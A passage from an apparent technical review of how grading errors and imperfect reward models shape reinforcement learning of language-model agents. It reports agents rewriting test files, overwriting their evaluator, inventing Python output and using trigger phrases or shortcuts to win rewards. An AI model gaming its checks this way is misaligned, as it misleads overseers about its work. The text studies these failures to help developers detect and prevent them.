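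Other apparent cases of tolerance involve systematic errors rather than random ones. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes replacing correct answers in the answer key with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly the whole key was wrong, whereas Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. Such a key rewards the same wrong answer every time, so the errors don't cancel over repeated attempts.

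These results make a high final score poor evidence that an agent learned from a noisy grader. A company that wants to know how much its grader contributes should also train a copy of the agent with random rewards and measure the difference, preferably on tasks written after the model's training data was collected. Lv and colleagues made this comparison by reversing half of the rewards, and that run failed, which shows that random rewards alone didn't produce their 72%. The narrow choice of models remains a weakness across the literature, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train an agent use a Qwen model.

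Even with these reservations, training can average out more random error than many developers expect. If random noise were the main problem, a grader would usually become useless for comparing agents before it became useless for training them. More often, a metric ranks finished agents well but fails once developers train on it. Plesner and colleagues saw this failure when they replaced the unit tests with a small language model. The agent's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the grader's rewards kept rising. A single run can't establish the cause, but the pattern is consistent with the agent having learned to trigger grading errors.

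## Grading errors an agent can learn to produce

Many real graders err in repeatable ways. A test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time, and a language-model judge may accept any answer that opens with a certain phrase. An agent can exploit such an error if it can learn to produce the feature that triggers it, but it can't learn to trigger random errors.

An error rate measured before training can be a poor predictor of the damage from exploitable errors, because it is an average over the outputs the agent produces at that point, and training changes those outputs. An error that hardly affects an evaluation can therefore dominate a training run as the agent learns to produce the outputs that trigger it.

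### How a 1% error can take over

Suppose 1% of the agent's patches are wrong but pass because they contain a feature the grader always accepts, such as a line that stops the test program early and reports success. The grader judges every other patch correctly, and 60% of them pass. The agent's true pass rate is then 59.4% (0.99 × 0.6), and its score is 60.4%. When the grader is used for evaluation, this error of one percentage point is less than half the standard error of a test with 500 tasks.

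Now the company trains the agent on this score. A simple model of the result is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Each type of output grows or shrinks in proportion to its share and to the difference between its reward and the average reward. If *x* is the share of patches with the feature and η is the learning rate, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \eta\,x\,\big[1 - (x + 0.6(1-x))\big] = 0.4\,\eta\,x(1-x)$$

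The log-odds of the feature, ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), therefore grow at a constant rate of 0.4η. They start at about −4.6 and reach zero, which corresponds to a 50% share, when the learning rate times the training time is about 11.5. The share reaches 99% when that product is about 23.

| Learning rate × time | Patches with the feature | Score | True pass rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
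| 0 | 1% | 60.4% | 59.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 7% | 63% | 56% | 16% |
| 11.5 | 50% | 80% | 30% | 71% |
| 23 | 99% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.6% |

Youden's index starts at 0.98 and stays above zero throughout, so the theory of random errors would predict steady improvement. The prediction fails here because the theory treats all wrong patches alike. This grader accepts every wrong patch that has the feature and rejects every other wrong patch, and training moves the agent toward the ones the grader accepts.

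### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that ordinary patches pass 60% of the time throughout training, which is realistic only if the agent can't learn to solve more of the tasks. A correct patch earns the same reward as one with the feature. If the agent learns to write both equally easily, they replace the wrong patches, which earn nothing, and the ratio between them stays the same. The agent would end with about 98.3% correct patches and 1.7% patches with the feature.

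According to the same equations, the feature ends up in more than half of the patches only if the agent learns to solve the tasks less than about a ninth as fast as in the favourable case. An exploit is therefore most dangerous on tasks that the agent finds too hard to learn.

A rare feature also spreads more slowly than the replicator equation predicts. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, the growth rate of the log-odds contains an extra factor of *x*(1 − *x*), which is about 0.01 when the share *x* is 1%. With that factor, the rise from 1% to 50% takes more than 20 times as long at the same learning rate. In either model, a feature that never appears cannot spread.

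Both models treat each type of output as separate. In a language model, an update that favours one output also changes the probability of similar ones, which can help or hinder an exploit. The calculation also leaves out chance variation between updates, limits on the size of each update and any penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of different grading errors in training runs. The agents, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, solved arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could track the true pass rate while rewarding the agents with a deliberately faulty grader. Each model trained for 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four attempts at each problem.

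The table shows how often the trained models answered 500 new problems correctly. Before training, Qwen solved 21% and OLMo 16%.

| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
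| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and repeatable false negatives mostly delayed learning, although when the grader rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps. If the grader rejected a particular format, the agent learned to avoid that format and then improved as usual. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English caused only a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that made the language-detection program misidentify the language.

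When the grader accepted approximate answers, the agent's true pass rate plateaued. By about step 50, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all attempts at a problem earned the same reward and the agent had little left to learn from. The pass rate didn't fall, because approximate arithmetic still has much in common with correct arithmetic.

The two trigger words had very different effects, although the grader treated them identically. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an answer and then mostly reasoned correctly. Models rewarded for "python" began writing Python code that was never run and making up its output. Rewarding the word reinforced this habit, and the true pass rate collapsed.

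Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern in three repetitions with different random seeds and in a run with the larger OLMo3-32B. But when training started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model, the model never wrote "python", so it never triggered that grading error and learned as if the grader were perfect.

### Which errors spread

To predict these outcomes, Egashira and colleagues measured two properties of a trigger before training. One is its initial frequency, the share of outputs that already contain it. The other is its conditional advantage, which measures whether outputs containing the trigger tend to be better or worse than other attempts at the same problem:

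$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here *S*<sub>*t*</sub> is the set of outputs that contain trigger *t*, and *A*\*(*y*) is the advantage that output *y* would receive from a perfect grader. In the earlier group of eight attempts, a phrase that appears in one correct attempt (+0.625) and three wrong ones (−0.375 each) has a conditional advantage of (0.625 − 3 × 0.375)/4 = −0.125 before division by the standard deviation.

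They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a grader that accepted any answer containing a different three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True pass rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

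Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning and led to a plateau. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start, but usually faded if they were rare. The agent rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had an equally negative conditional advantage but was half as common at the start, and the agent rewarded for it learned to solve the problems without using the phrase.

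The fading of "let me verify" contradicts the replicator example, in which a feature that always earns the full reward can't lose ground. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive an equation that allows it. Let *A* be the share of outputs that the grader accepts and *q* the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the grader never rejects a correct output and the agent follows the average update, then

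$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = A(1-A)\Big[(h-g)\cdot(g-n) + q\,\lVert h-g\rVert^2\Big]$$

The vectors *h*, *g* and *n* are the directions for changing the model's internal numbers that make accepted errors, correct outputs and rejected outputs, respectively, more likely. The first term in the brackets is positive if learning to prefer correct outputs over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs, and negative if that learning suppresses the errors. The second term is never negative, and it grows with *q* because more common errors receive more of the reward.

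This roughly matches the experiments. When accepted errors are rare, the second term is small, so ordinary learning can eliminate them. Once they are common, they reinforce themselves. The equation describes only the current moment because all three vectors change as the agent learns.

A trigger's reliability also matters. When the grader accepted answers with "python" only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the agents stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally. The replicator model suggests that this is because, once an agent earns the reward on more than half of its honest attempts, a trick that works half the time yields less reward than solving the problem.

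A grader with a lower error rate can still produce worse agents. Egashira and colleagues restricted the grader that accepted approximate answers so that it accepted approximations only above the correct value or only below it. The restricted grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the agents ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because it consistently pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

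Initial frequency and conditional advantage are useful clues, but the evidence for them comes from one arithmetic task with hand-made errors. All 51 phrases had initial frequencies between 5% and 15%, and 18 of the runs hit a time limit before their planned end. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a higher initial rate of hacking doesn't necessarily lead to an earlier takeover, and that the same starting policy can begin hacking at very different times under different training settings.

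Agents seem somewhat less likely to learn an exploit that they very rarely produce. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), one agent produced a potential exploit only 5 times in 76,800 attempts and never began to use it regularly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes adding known biases to a language-model judge, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. According to Gupta and Joshi, agents exploited six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. A short trial run could therefore miss an error that an agent would exploit in a longer run.

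### A leak that did not spread

Ordinary test suites also accept wrong programs, but agents don't always learn to exploit this. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether they do, using MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks, rewarding some with the MBPP tests and others with the MBPP+ tests. Each group had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and the criterion for a harmful effect before collecting the data.

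The agents trained with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the other group, but finished 0.20 points behind it on 292 held-out tasks. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set. Both groups improved on the starting model, so the small gap doesn't mean that both runs failed.

The share of rewarded programs that were false positives also showed no clear trend, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth. The evidence is weaker for the Llama model than for the DeepSeek model, because the Llama test would probably have missed a rise of four points over the whole run.

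One reason is that a wrong program that passes earns no more than a correct one, as in the favourable version of the replicator example. The wrong programs also had little in common. On the task with the most verified errors, all 55 were different. "Certainly" works on every arithmetic problem, so its rewards add up across tasks, but a wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP task would probably fail those for the next. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, which suggests that training rewarded existing errors without teaching the agent to seek them out.

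The grader also rewarded fewer wrong programs than the extra tests suggested. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests in the main experiment and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems with the extra tests or the way they were run.

The study's results make an average loss of 1.5 points or more unlikely for these small models and short tasks. The study can't reliably detect losses between about 0.2 and 1.5 points, and an average can hide damage to particular tasks. On held-out tasks with leaky tests, the agents trained with the original tests ended 1.6 points behind, but this comparison wasn't part of the original plan, and with the DeepSeek model they finished ahead. The results also don't cover larger agents that can inspect or edit the files a grader uses.

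### Logic checkers and language-model judges

A grader can be entirely rule-based and still reward the wrong behaviour. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a rule that explains the difference, such as that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker tests only whether the answer assigns the right direction to each train in the puzzle, so a model can also pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

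Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with rewards from this checker and the other with rewards from a stricter one. The stricter checker renamed the trains before testing the answer, so a general rule still worked but a list of names failed. For the copy trained with the ordinary checker, the rewards from both checkers rose together until about step 250. Then the ordinary reward kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. The copy trained with the stricter checker showed almost no gap.

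An audit of the model's outputs at step 200 would have found the ordinary checker almost always right. The checker already had the error, but the model had not yet learned to produce the answers that triggered it.

Released models use the same shortcut. GPT-5 nano listed trains on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, whereas the larger GPT-5 did so on only 4 of the full 1,000. GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle setting and more than 80 at the highest. The open model OLMo-3 32B used none, but OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer, used 13. Most of the shortcuts were on harder puzzles, which fits the idea that exploits gain the most reward when legitimate attempts usually fail.

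The training comparison is better evidence about the cause than these counts, because OpenAI has not published how it trained its models. Two other OLMo models trained with reinforcement learning used no shortcuts, so this kind of training doesn't always produce shortcuts. The controlled experiment used only one 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of puzzle.

Language-model judges can fail more abruptly. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment in which 94% of an agent's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another, 10 runs on the same mathematics problems differed only in their random seed, and 5 of them collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Measuring the judge and the starting policy may therefore not be enough to predict whether a particular run will fail.

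### Exploits inherited from training data

An agent may also start reinforcement learning with an exploit it copied from another model. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a puzzle in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The agent could edit both its solution file and the test file, so it could earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passed. A separate check against the original puzzle showed which rewards were genuine.

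Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning. Two learned to cheat, while the other six improved at the puzzle even though the same exploits were available to them.

They then trained the same six models to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before starting reinforcement learning. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but o4-mini had occasionally cheated, and about 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining examples contained an exploit. After this imitation training, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, two Qwen models began cheating within 100 steps and eventually cheated in 80–90% of their attempts, and their true success rates fell.

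When Khalifa and colleagues removed the small share of bad examples and repeated the process with one of the two Qwen models, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. The examples also influenced how the model cheated. After imitating o4-mini, it nearly always rewrote the test, whereas a smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat without examples changed the target number.

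Susceptibility varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after seeing the same examples, and Llama-3.2-3B cheated in fewer than 20% of attempts. But when Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of bad examples to between 5% and 20%, using a smaller set of 2,000, Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate rose to about 80%. A model that doesn't learn a rare exploit may still learn it if the exploit is more common at the start.

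Cheating also carried over to other programming tasks. For one Qwen model, the share of passing solutions that a language-model monitor flagged as cheating rose from 3% to 38% on HumanEval, another set of Python problems. Many of the flagged solutions returned the answers that the visible tests expected. The monitor agreed only moderately with human reviewers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

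An agent's opportunities to earn reward honestly also affect whether it learns to hack its grader. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, an agent could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Its first attempts to do so failed, and it went back to solving the tasks. Later it tried again, and eventually 99.9% of its outputs were hacks and 1.2% of its solutions were correct. The agent returned to hacking most readily when honest work seldom earned a reward.

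### Structure matters more than rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey of 58 studies that the structure of grading errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that an agent can find and reproduce can cause a plateau or a collapse, even when they are rare at first. Errors that the agent can't turn into a repeatable strategy usually cause gradual or limited damage.

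An 8.5% false positive rate, like the one Datacurve measured on SWE-Bench Pro, isn't enough to tell whether a grader is safe to train on. If the wrongly accepted patches are unrelated mistakes, they may do little more than inflate the training score, but if many of them use the same trick, the agent could learn to use it on every task.

The evidence for the survey's conclusion is narrower than the number of studies suggests. Nearly all of the studies use Qwen models, and Khalifa and colleagues' results show how differently other models can respond. Most of the training studies use mathematical tasks, and several important findings rest on a single run or a single pairing of agent and judge. The survey, which covers work up to September 2026, found audits of the graders used for multi-step agent tasks but no studies of the effects of training agents on those graders.

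## Deciding how hard to optimise an imperfect reward

A company that knows its reward is imperfect still has to decide how hard to optimise it, by setting how many outputs to choose from or how long to train. Going too far may only waste effort, or it may produce a worse agent than stopping earlier would have. Which happens depends largely on the errors among the highest-scoring outputs, which an average error rate barely reflects.

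### When more selection only wastes effort

Suppose the company replaces its pass-or-fail tests with a reward model that gives each patch a numerical score. The patches' true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. Reliability is then 0.5, so half of a high score's lead over the average reflects true value. The highest-scoring of 16 patches scores 2.5 above average and has a true value 1.2 above average. With 1,000 patches the figures are 4.6 and 2.3, and with a million they are 6.9 and 3.4.

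On average, the winning patch's true value keeps rising at half the rate of its score, however many patches the company compares, but each further gain requires comparing many more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* concludes that if true value falls while the score rises, the errors can't be independent and normally distributed.

### Errors with heavy tails

The result changes when very large errors are more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, from heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of an error larger than *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

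The table compares normal errors with errors from a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom). Both error distributions have a standard deviation of 1, so reliability is 0.5 either way. True values are normally distributed, and all figures are distances above average.

| Score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
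| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

A patch scores 10 when its true value and its error add up to 10. If errors are normal, a true value of 5 with an error of 5 is far more likely than a true value of 0 with an error of 10. If errors are heavy-tailed, an error of nearly 10 is more likely, so the score is almost no guide to the patch's true value. About one patch in 4,500 scores above 10 with heavy-tailed errors, so a company that compared tens of thousands of patches would usually choose one that is barely better than average. It would do better comparing a few dozen.

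Kwa and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose the errors are independent of true value. If their tail is heavy enough compared with that of true value, the expected true value of outputs whose measured reward exceeds a threshold returns to the average over all outputs as the threshold rises. If the errors have a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.

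### Why a KL penalty may not help

A common safeguard is the KL penalty described earlier. For a trained policy π and a starting policy π<sub>0</sub>, KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible outputs *y*. The penalty is meant to keep the agent near the kinds of output for which the reward is accurate. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, however, a policy can earn a high average score even though its distribution over outputs hardly changes.

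Under the heavy-tailed distribution in the table, the starting policy produces a patch that scores above 100 about twice in ten million attempts, and such patches score about 150 on average. A new policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by 1.5 with a KL divergence of about 0.10. A policy that produces patches scoring above 10,000 once in 10,000 attempts raises it by the same amount with a KL divergence of about 0.002. Neither policy writes noticeably better patches than the starting one. With normal errors, the smallest KL divergence that can raise the average score by 1.5 is 0.56, and the policy that achieves this raises true value by 0.75.

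Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist but don't show that training finds them. They expect both the score and the KL divergence to grow in ordinary training. Scores can't grow without limit when the reward has an upper limit, so this failure can't occur with the company's unit tests, which give either 0 or 1. A bounded reward can still have exploitable errors, however.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. A search for text that Starling would score unusually highly found little to exploit. Using the best result in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These checks can't rule out rarer or larger errors, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

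### Errors that depend on true value

Even light-tailed errors can stop true value from rising if they are larger for some outputs than for others. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, patches with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other patches have no error. The scores are right on average at every level of true value. But true values of 8 are so rare that a patch scoring 8 almost certainly has a true value of at most 1 and a large error. As the company selects harder, the expected true value levels off near 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the patches with errors, those with true values closest to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score.) If the large errors instead affected only patches that are worse than average, hard selection would push true value below its starting level.

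Scoring the winner on new data, the usual remedy for the winner's curse, can fail because a grader can make the same error on any sample. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies programs that make decisions such as which city to settle each refugee in. Researchers train a model on past placements to predict employment, choose the placements with the highest predictions, and then use a model to estimate the gain. Careful researchers split the data and train separate models for choosing placements and estimating the gain.

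Splitting the data fails when both models are wrong in the same way. Suppose longer patches are better up to 100 lines and worse beyond that, and most past patches are short. Two straight-line models fitted to separate halves of the data will both predict that a 500-line patch is excellent. An agent that learns to write such patches to score well on the first model will also score well on the second. More data would only make the two models agree more closely. Bastani and colleagues show that flexible models can also fail this way, because the techniques that prevent overfitting pull predictions toward zero where data are scarce.

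To measure the effect, they simulated refugee placements in which no method could beat random assignment. The standard evaluation still showed employment gains of about 60%, similar to the 22–75% reported in published studies of real placements. The simulation doesn't show that the published gains were false, and one of the teams has since published new estimates that don't rely on a predictive model. But Bastani and colleagues found that 53 of 55 papers on such decisions in the journal *Management Science* had used the flawed method.

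Agent developers can run the new policy and have a trusted grader check its output, whereas nobody can observe how a refugee would have fared in a different city.

### What a low test error guarantees

A reward model with low error on test data may still be unsafe to optimise. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret, meaning that the trained policy's true value is close to the best achievable. But they also prove that for any fixed test error, there are realistic data distributions for which regret can be large.

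The results are compatible because the data determine how low the error must be. Suppose true values and scores lie between 0 and 1, and a reward model scores every patch correctly except those that use one trick, which score 1 but have a true value of 0. If one test patch in 10,000 uses the trick, the average test error is 0.0001. An agent that learns to use the trick every time earns a perfect score with patches whose true value is 0.

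Now suppose that every patch the agent could produce makes up at least 1% of the test data. An average error of 0.0001 then allows an error of at most 0.01 on any patch. In general, if training makes no output more than *C* times as common as it was in the test data, the average error under the new policy is at most *C* times the test error. Regret is at most twice that, provided the best policy satisfies the same limit and training finds the highest-scoring policy:

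$$\text{regret} \le 2C \times \text{test error}$$

In the first case *C* is 10,000, which gives a bound of 2. That bound is useless because values lie between 0 and 1. In the second case *C* is 100, so regret is at most 0.02. A language model can produce so many different outputs that *C* is usually enormous. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems persist when training penalises movement away from a starting policy.

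### Almost any imperfect reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask for a stronger guarantee, that raising the average score can never lower the average true value. They call a reward and a true value function hackable if the reward ranks some policy above another that has a higher average true value.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the pair of true and proxy rewards is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. A set of rooms that earns more proxy reward than another can then be worth the same,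 but never less.

This guarantee no longer holds once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first earns a higher reward (1 versus 0.9) but has a lower true value (1 versus 1.9).

A reward and the true value are an unhackable pair if no change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (policies that may choose actions at random), a pair is unhackable only if one of the two functions is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so in every other case some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

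Skalse and colleagues prove that restricting the policies to any finite set allows some non-trivial unhackable pairs. The company's 16 finished agents are a finite set, so a flawed metric could rank them all correctly. But training can reach policies outside this set, where the same metric can fail. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) obtains a guarantee by comparing only two policies, the optimised one and a reference policy. That guarantee doesn't cover the policies the agent passes through during training.

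Hackability is a very strict test, since a single harmful change makes a reward hackable even if the change is tiny or training would never make it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open the question of when a hackable reward is safe under limited optimisation. In one earlier study they review, hand-made rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

### Measuring the peak

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how much optimisation it took before true value began to fall. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true value. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against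 a small reward model and scored its answers with the large one.

They used two methods. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. This gives a KL divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The other method was reinforcement learning. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in true reward, *R*:

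$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. α describes the initial gain and β the harm that grows with distance. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

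(A figure caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln *d* − β, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The paper plots the coefficients without listing their values. With illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.15 for best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers.

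| Answers compared | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.54 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.40 |

In this example, choosing from 16 answers already achieves 90% of the largest possible gain. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is therefore loses little by stopping early, and could lose much more by going too far.

The researchers chose the formula for the best-of-*n* curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held for up to 60,000. They attribute the decline in true reward mostly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation,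 but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so a KL limit that works for one method can't simply be applied to the other. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It produced higher scores at a given KL divergence but no measurable improvement in true reward, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings. The experiments don't account for any difference between the large reward model and what people want.

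Later studies with similar set-ups also found that true reward rises and then falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that combining several reward models reduces the problem, although shared errors remain. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with a more robust reward model shortened answers by 40% and raised the agent's win rate on a standard chat benchmark by 7%.

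Another option is to update the reward model as the agent changes. The formula for reinforcement learning implies that dividing a run into *k* equal stages, each with a newly trained reward model, adds β*d* ln *k* to the final true reward. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in the stages add up. The formula's prediction can't hold for arbitrarily many stages. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes updating the reward model continually, using the agent's internal states. It illustrates the problem with a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

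### Whether accuracy predicts the trained agent

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model ranks correctly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained agent, and reward models with similar accuracy produced quite different agents.

One reason is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers an agent is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. The minimum training time scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum ten times as long. In the extreme case, all eight attempts at a coding task pass and the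 variance is zero.

Razin and colleagues tested this with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, again treating a large reward model's scores as the true reward. One reward ranked every pair correctly but compressed the differences between scores, so its variance was 0.11. It improved the agent much more slowly than learned reward models that ranked only 59–66% of the agent's own answers correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

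After one pass, score variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83, and accuracy on the agent's own answers at −0.28. An average of the two had the highest correlation, 0.94. The comparison includes only a handful of rewards, and the compressed one was built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule. Accuracy matters more in best-of-*n* sampling, where only the ranking counts, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

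Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 public reward models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. For each model, they plotted its scores and the true accuracy of the chosen answers as best-of-*n* selection became stronger. They divided the area between the two curves by the area under the true accuracy curve. This ratio predicted the performance of agents after reinforcement learning fairly well, with an *r*² above 0.7, but measuring it took more than 500,000 model runs for each reward model.

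Kim and colleagues therefore looked for a test that takes less computation and gives similar results. A common design, which checks whether a reward model prefers a human-written solution to a wrong one from GPT-4, explained 3% of the variation in their measure for one of the two agents. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens (short pieces of text) and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well by favouring shorter solutions. Requiring three correct solutions to outscore three wrong ones, all from a variety of models, explained 94%. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because it is the best result from 16 designs compared on only 14 reward models. The designs that matched the measure most closely were not the best predictors of performance after reinforcement learning.

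### Errors that speed up learning

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that some errors do no harm and others help. Suppose an agent's patches are fully correct 1% of the time, partly correct 10% of the time and wrong otherwise, with true values of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average is −0.8. In their model, training raises an output's internal score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average:

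- for fully correct patches, 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018;
- for partly correct patches, 0.10 × 1.6 = 0.16.

Partly correct patches are worth less than fully correct ones but gain about nine times as fast. As they take over, the average reward rises toward 0.8 and the advantage of a fully correct patch shrinks to 0.2, while its probability falls further. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall here arbitrarily long. If the grader wrongly gives partly correct patches −1, the agent moves directly toward fully correct ones and reaches them sooner.

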